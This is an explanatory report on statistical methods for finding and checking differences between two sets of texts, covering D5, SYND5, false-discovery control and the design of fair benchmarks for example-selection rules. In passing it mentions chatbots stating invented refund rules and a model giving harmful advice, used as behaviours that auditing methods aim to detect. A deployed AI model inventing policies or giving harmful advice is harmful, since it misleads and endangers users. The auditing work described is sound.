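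Stopping early limits the noise, and Dunlap and colleagues found that new scales reduced the error little after three to five rounds. But accuracy is a rather insensitive measure for deciding when to stop. In the chatbot example, a predictor that uses only lists is right 70% of the time. Adding billing raises this to 72%, and then adding apologies raises it to 73%. A company that required a gain of two points would stop before accepting apologies, even though they are three times as common in A as in B. It would do better to check whether each new hypothesis has a significant weight in the regression once the others are included.

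The company can also add some random replies to each prompt in the later rounds, to show the proposer whether a pattern occurs outside the errors. Texts that are still badly misjudged after several rounds are best left out of further prompts and read by a person, since many of them may be in the wrong file.

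## Testing the hypotheses and the selection rule

A hypothesis drawn from a well-chosen sample can still be false, so a system needs to check it on texts that weren't used to produce it. A selection rule can also produce mostly true hypotheses but miss the most important difference between the sets. To compare rules, researchers therefore need sets whose differences they already know, which take much more work to prepare than held-out texts.

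### Why selected samples exaggerate a difference

Apologies have a validity of 1.00 when measured on the 5% of replies that the classifier is surest about, five times their validity in the full sets. Holding out some of these top-ranked replies for the check wouldn't help, because they were selected in the same way. The check has to use replies drawn at random from the full sets or, for a hypothesis about refunds only, from all the refund replies.

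Random draws can also exaggerate scores if the system picks and evaluates its best hypotheses on the same texts. Suppose a proposer lists 60 unrelated hypotheses, each true of 30% of A and 30% of B, and the verifier scores them on 200 texts per set. None describes a real difference, but the best will typically score about 0.11 by luck, and its expected score on new texts is zero. The replies in the prompt do less harm when the verifier reads all the texts, because 20 replies out of 1,000 can add only about 0.02 to a hypothesis's validity.

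The remedy is to split each set of texts first. One part is used to select examples, propose hypotheses and choose among them, and the other is held out for the final check. If the method loops back to texts that its hypotheses haven't explained, the verifier's scores influence every round, so the final check needs texts that no round has used.

Similar texts should also stay in the same part when the data is divided. Pope and colleagues keep all replies to one prompt together, since a hypothesis that fits one reply will probably fit the others. A company would do the same with copies of a stock message.

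Holding texts back for checking makes rare differences harder to confirm. If the company holds back half of its replies, that half contains ten of the 20 invented refund rules on average. Ten cases in 500 replies from A against none in 500 from B just pass D5's significance limit of 0.001, but nine cases don't. The held-out half contains at least ten cases in only about 59% of random splits.

### How D5 checked its findings with people

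Zhong and colleagues ran D5 on 675 real problems, each with two collections to compare. They split every collection in half. D5 proposed hypotheses and checked them with its automatic verifier using only the first half, and the human check used the second half. In total, 3,296 hypotheses passed the automatic check.

Having people check all 3,296 hypotheses was too expensive. The researchers spent about $1,500 on 21 of them, and at that rate the full list would have cost about $235,000. They picked the 21 by hand, looking for hypotheses that were relevant, typical of how people might use the system, possible to judge without expert knowledge, and likely to reach significance with fewer than 200 texts. They kept 13, a success rate of 62%. That rate is weak evidence about the other 3,275 because the researchers had chosen promising cases.

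Some of the eight rejected hypotheses may also be true. Zhong and colleagues chose the number of texts so that a hypothesis could reach a p-value of 0.005 if its automatic score was right. If human ratings give only half that validity and vary about as much, the same number of texts gives a p-value of about 0.10.

### Limiting false discoveries

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. With 21 tests and a limit of 0.05, about one false hypothesis would pass by luck even if all 21 were false. D5 therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false hypotheses among those the researcher keeps. With m hypotheses and a limit q on that share, it works as follows:

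1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the hypothesis at rank k a limit of kq/m.
3. Find the lowest-placed hypothesis whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Keep that hypothesis and everything ranked above it.

If all m hypotheses were false, a p-value cutoff of t would let through mt of them on average. So when k hypotheses pass, the share of them that are false is at most about mt/k. Setting this share equal to q gives the limit t = kq/m.

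D5 used m = 21 and q = 0.10. These are some of the published p-values:

| Rank | Hypothesis | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions children or family | 0.00001 | 0.0048 |
| 7 | Has an informal tone | 0.0024 | 0.0333 |
| 11 | Uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.0247 | 0.0524 |
| 12 | Contains business or finance keywords | 0.0289 | 0.0571 |
| 13 | Mentions disasters and crimes | 0.0703 | 0.0619 |

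By this calculation, the standard procedure would keep 12 hypotheses. The thirteenth, a difference between news headlines from 2010 and 2014, has a validity of only 0.03 and narrowly misses its limit. The stricter Bonferroni correction would apply the first limit, 0.0048, to every hypothesis and keep seven. It limits the chance of even one false finding, which is more caution than most exploratory work needs.

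Paraphrases can weaken the procedure. If ten of the hypotheses reword one true difference, all ten pass and raise the limit for the next hypothesis, which may be false and unrelated. The company should merge paraphrases before testing. Pope and colleagues do something similar after testing by grouping hypotheses whose scores rise and fall together across the same texts.

They apply the procedure with q = 0.05 when searching for side effects of changes to language models. One test compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 hypotheses passed, which is evidence that the method doesn't report differences that don't exist. But on prompts that ask a model to complete factual sentences, an average of ten out of 50 passed, mostly because the altered model gave vaguer or less accurate answers. So a result of zero applies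 only to the kind of text tested.

A hypothesis can also pass the test when only part of it is true. Pope and colleagues found that their hypotheses often combine several differences, because a longer description helps the verifier tell the models apart. "Apologises and offers a discount" might pass even if only the apologies differ between the models. Testing each part separately would reveal this.

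Some systems use a simple threshold. Jiang and colleagues count a difference as valid if a property is more common in one set by more than one percentage point. With 1,000 texts per set and a property whose true rate is 30% in both, chance alone would produce such a gap in the proposed direction about 30% of the time. The threshold works as a first filter, but the differences that pass it still need a significance test.

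### Why automatic scores were higher than human ones

People found much smaller differences than D5's verifier did:

| Hypothesis | Automatic validity | Human validity |
|---|---|---|
| References pop culture | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Contains business or finance keywords | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Discusses the coronavirus | 0.27 | 0.21 |
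| Mentions children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The automatic score was higher than the human score for all 13. The gap would probably be wider across all 21, since the 13 stayed on the list partly because their human scores were high enough.

The change of judge probably explains most of this gap. Flan-T5, a language model, produced the automatic scores on the first half of the data, and crowdworkers produced the human scores on the second. Overfitting to the first half probably explains less. Judging from the p-values, the random error in the automatic score for legroom was only about 0.03. Picking the highest-scoring of 60 hypotheses might inflate the score by chance by two or three times that amount, much less than the gap of 0.22.

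The human scores aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Crowdworkers who were fairly sure of an answer could choose "likely yes" or "likely no", which count as 0.75 and 0.25. If they did this for every text, validity would halve even with no disagreement about which texts fit the hypothesis. "Confusing" answers also pull the average towards the middle. Running Flan-T5 on the second half as well would separate the causes. Any drop in its scores between the halves would come from the texts, and the remaining gap between its scores and the human ones would come from the change of judge.

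Zhong and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two scores and call the automatic score informative but unreliable. Newer models should judge texts better than Flan-T5, but their errors can still change conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested hypotheses twice, once with labels from language models and once with human labels. In 35% to 42% of cases, depending on the model, the two estimates of the effect differed by more than chance would explain.

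Properties that a computer can count are easy to check. Kempf and colleagues found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more often than the stable version. Their judge applied this hypothesis to 11.4% of the pairs of replies, and a text search found tables in 13.9% of the preview's replies and 0.7% of the stable version's. To check hypotheses about apologies or invented rules, the company would have people label a random sample of a few hundred replies and compare their labels with the verifier's.

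### Rare differences need two numbers

A low validity can describe two very different situations. Kempf and colleagues therefore replace it with two measures, both taken on 500 held-out prompts. Frequency is the share of reply pairs in which the judge finds the behaviour more in one reply than in the other. Accuracy is how often, in those pairs, the hypothesis points to the right model. Multiplying them in the following way recovers the overall difference:

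difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

The hypothesis about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, so the difference is 0.034. A hypothesis that applies to every pair and picks the right model 51.7% of the time has the same difference. But the harmful-advice hypothesis was right in all 17 pairs it applied to, which guessing would achieve about once in 131,000 attempts. Guessing would do as well as the second hypothesis about one time in five.

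Like the harmful advice, the invented refund rules have very low validity, but a reply that contains one almost certainly came from chatbot A.

### What SYND5 tests

Researchers can use held-out texts to check whether a hypothesis is true, but not to find differences that a system missed. To detect those, Zhong and colleagues built SYND5, the 300 artificial problems with known answers. They had GPT-4 and Claude write roughly 54,000 texts that each combine a topic, a genre and a language, such as a rap in French about a sports team.

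The two sets in each problem differ completely in a distractor, such as language, and often only partly in the target, such as topic. Only the target difference counts as correct. Zhong and colleagues ran each proposer with and without a stated goal, and with and without the verifier. The system returned its highest-scoring hypothesis when it used the verifier and a random one from the proposer's list when it didn't.

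| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-3 | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

Like billing in the chatbot logs, the distractor is a real difference, so the verifier alone can't remove it. The goal leads the proposer to leave the distractor off its list, and the verifier can then choose the best of what remains.

Scores also depend on how strictly the marker compares answers. Claude marked the results in the table and accepted only hypotheses with the same meaning as the correct one. With GPT-3 as the marker, the best score fell from 27% to 23%. When answers with a related meaning also counted, the best score rose to 53%. On a version built from *New York Times* articles, GPT-4 found the correct difference in 55% of problems with the goal and the verifier, and in 16% with neither.

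These results don't test how to choose examples, because SYND5's sets of ten texts fit into one prompt. VisDiffBench has larger sets, but they are so pure that random draws already work well. Someone could build a better test from SYND5's 54,000 texts, which include about 60 for each combination of topic, genre and language. That is enough to make sets of several hundred texts in which only some of the texts show the difference.

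### Experiments that change only the examples

A limited search of preprints, including some from 2025 and 2026, found no study that compares two sets of texts and varies only the rule for choosing samples, while keeping the proposer and verifier fixed. The closest experiments come from research on describing features inside language models.

Paulo and colleagues kept the explaining and scoring models fixed. Drawing examples from the whole range of a feature's activations, or drawing a set number from each part of that range, gave significantly better scores than using only the strongest examples. Showing more examples seemed to bring little further benefit.

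*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the opposite for neurons in models that read both pictures and text. Descriptions of text neurons scored 0.240 when they came from five of the 20 strongest examples and 0.149 when they came from five random ones. For visual neurons, the scores were closer, at 0.160 and 0.140. But the random examples came from all 23,000 items, so many may hardly have activated the neuron. The test also used other items from the same top 20, which favours descriptions of strong examples. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Drawing examples broadly seems useful as long as they still have the property, and a fair test has to cover the same range of texts that the description is supposed to fit.

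The variety of the available texts also matters. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given feature. Descriptions based on these texts were narrow, as descriptions drawn from extreme examples often are. They matched 38% of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from ordinary text. Choosing the generated texts for diversity instead of strength didn't close the gap. The model tends to write similar texts for the same feature, which limits the variety any selection rule can achieve.

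The closest comparison for clusters is in *AgentGrad* (2026), a method for improving the prompts of AI systems. A language model reads notes on what went wrong in individual cases and summarises each batch of notes as one general correction. The system scored 73.9 on a question-answering test with batches of similar notes and 71.6 with random batches. On a second test, the scores were 95.2 and 94.8. This is weak support for grouping similar texts, because each score averages only three runs and the first gap is less than twice its standard error.

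Three runs may be far too few. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly redrew the examples for about 250 features and scored the descriptions again. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores due to stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that redrawing changes nothing, and they treated anything below 0.50 as poor. Their estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.35 across four kinds of score and two models. The average score over all features hardly changed, so it hid the problem. The wording of the descriptions also stayed similar while their scores changed.

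Stronger differences produce steadier results. Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and looked for the change using prompts about the other 35. In each of four runs with fresh samples, at least one group of prompts revealed each persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. Results were less stable when they made a weaker change, editing ten facts in a model. The number of hypotheses that passed on one set of prompts averaged 41 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.

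### A fair test of selection rules

A fair test needs texts that look real and differences the researcher controls. *What's the Difference?* (2025) sets a precedent with three benchmarks that plant differences in texts. One swaps the pronouns in a chosen percentage of stories about doctors, and another varies how often the differences occur. Planting a difference in the texts is safer than training it into a model, because a trained behaviour may never appear in the replies, as happened with the hidden assumption about the user's gender.

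The chatbot example can serve as a template. The researcher starts with 4,000 real replies from one chatbot, half of them about billing, and divides them into two sets of 2,000. A language model then removes existing lists and apologies from the replies and adds the planted properties at fixed rates. It has to rewrite every reply, including those that receive no property, because otherwise the rewriting itself becomes a difference between the sets.

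| Planted property | Set A | Set B | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a bulleted list | 60% | 20% | A strong difference |
| Apologises to the customer | 30% | 10% | A difference that a stronger one may hide |
| Links to a help page | 30% | 20% | A weak but common difference |
| Is about billing | 70% | 30% | A confounder |
| States an invented refund rule | 2% | 0% | A rare difference within one subject |

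The researcher can plant the billing difference without rewriting any replies, by putting more of the billing replies into A. The researcher holds out half of each set, including half of the replies with each planted property, and uses only the other half to select examples and propose hypotheses.

The test also needs a version with nothing planted and billing spread evenly. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses this kind of control in a benchmark for audits of language models. The benchmark rebuilds datasets from real answers and plants effects of known size in some but none in others, so any finding in the others is false. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%, a system should report a difference in at most about one in 20 runs with nothing planted. A higher rate would suggest that the held-out texts influenced the choice of hypotheses or that the rewriting left a detectable trace in the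 texts.

Every rule uses the same proposer, verifier, goal and number of texts. Ten prompts per run is reasonable, with each prompt containing 20 replies from A, 20 from B and a request for ten hypotheses. Random sampling would use ten fresh draws, the cluster rule would use one prompt for each of ten clusters, and the rule for unexplained texts would use five rounds of two prompts. The results should separately report the computation needed to train classifiers and produce embeddings.

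Some selection rules change the prompt in other ways besides the choice of examples. Matched replies appear side by side, so the test should include random pairs in the same layout. The rule for unexplained texts adds a list of the differences already found, so one version of random sampling should include such a list too. Without these controls, we could attribute an improvement to the choice of examples when it came from the layout or the list.

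The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If a proposer notices an invented rule only when one prompt contains two cases, ten random prompts should reveal the rule in 46% of runs, while a good refund cluster should reveal it in 95%. About 10 to 15 runs per rule could detect a gap that large. Telling 50% from 70% takes about 90 runs per rule. These runs should cover several rewritten versions of the sets, since one version may happen to suit a particular rule.

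The main result is recovery, the share of runs that find each planted difference. Because the researcher knows which replies received each property, a language model doesn't have to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Instead, the verifier can apply each hypothesis to the held-out replies, and the hypothesis counts as a match if the verifier's answers agree closely enough with the planted labels, for example with an F1 of at least 0.8. Recovery is worth recording both before and after the verifier ranks the hypotheses, because a selection rule may lead the proposer to the invented refund rules and a ranking by overall validity may then rank them low.

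Validity on held-out texts then shows how many of the other hypotheses are true. For hypotheses about refunds, the researcher should also measure validity within the refund replies. Billing is a real difference, so hypotheses about it shouldn't count as false, but the researcher should report how many of the top five hypotheses are about billing.

Variety needs a separate measure because a system can fill its list with rewordings of one hypothesis. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that D5's scores don't reward diverse findings and that its output is sometimes repetitive, such as two versions of a complaint about rude staff. Counting how many different planted properties appear in the top five hypotheses would reveal the repetition, as would merging hypotheses that get nearly the same answers when tested on the same replies.

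To measure stability, the researcher can compare the top hypotheses from two runs of the same rule, dividing the number that both lists share by the total number of different hypotheses in the two lists. van der Ben and colleagues suggest that this overlap should be at least twice what chance would produce. High stability isn't enough, since a rule that found only a difference in bulleted lists every time would be perfectly stable.

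Planted differences may be easier to describe than natural ones, so the researcher should also test the best rules on a real pair of sets. There is no complete list of the differences between real sets, but the researcher can pool the hypotheses from all the rules, check them on the same held-out texts and count how many of the true ones each rule found. This method would still miss any difference that none of the rules found.
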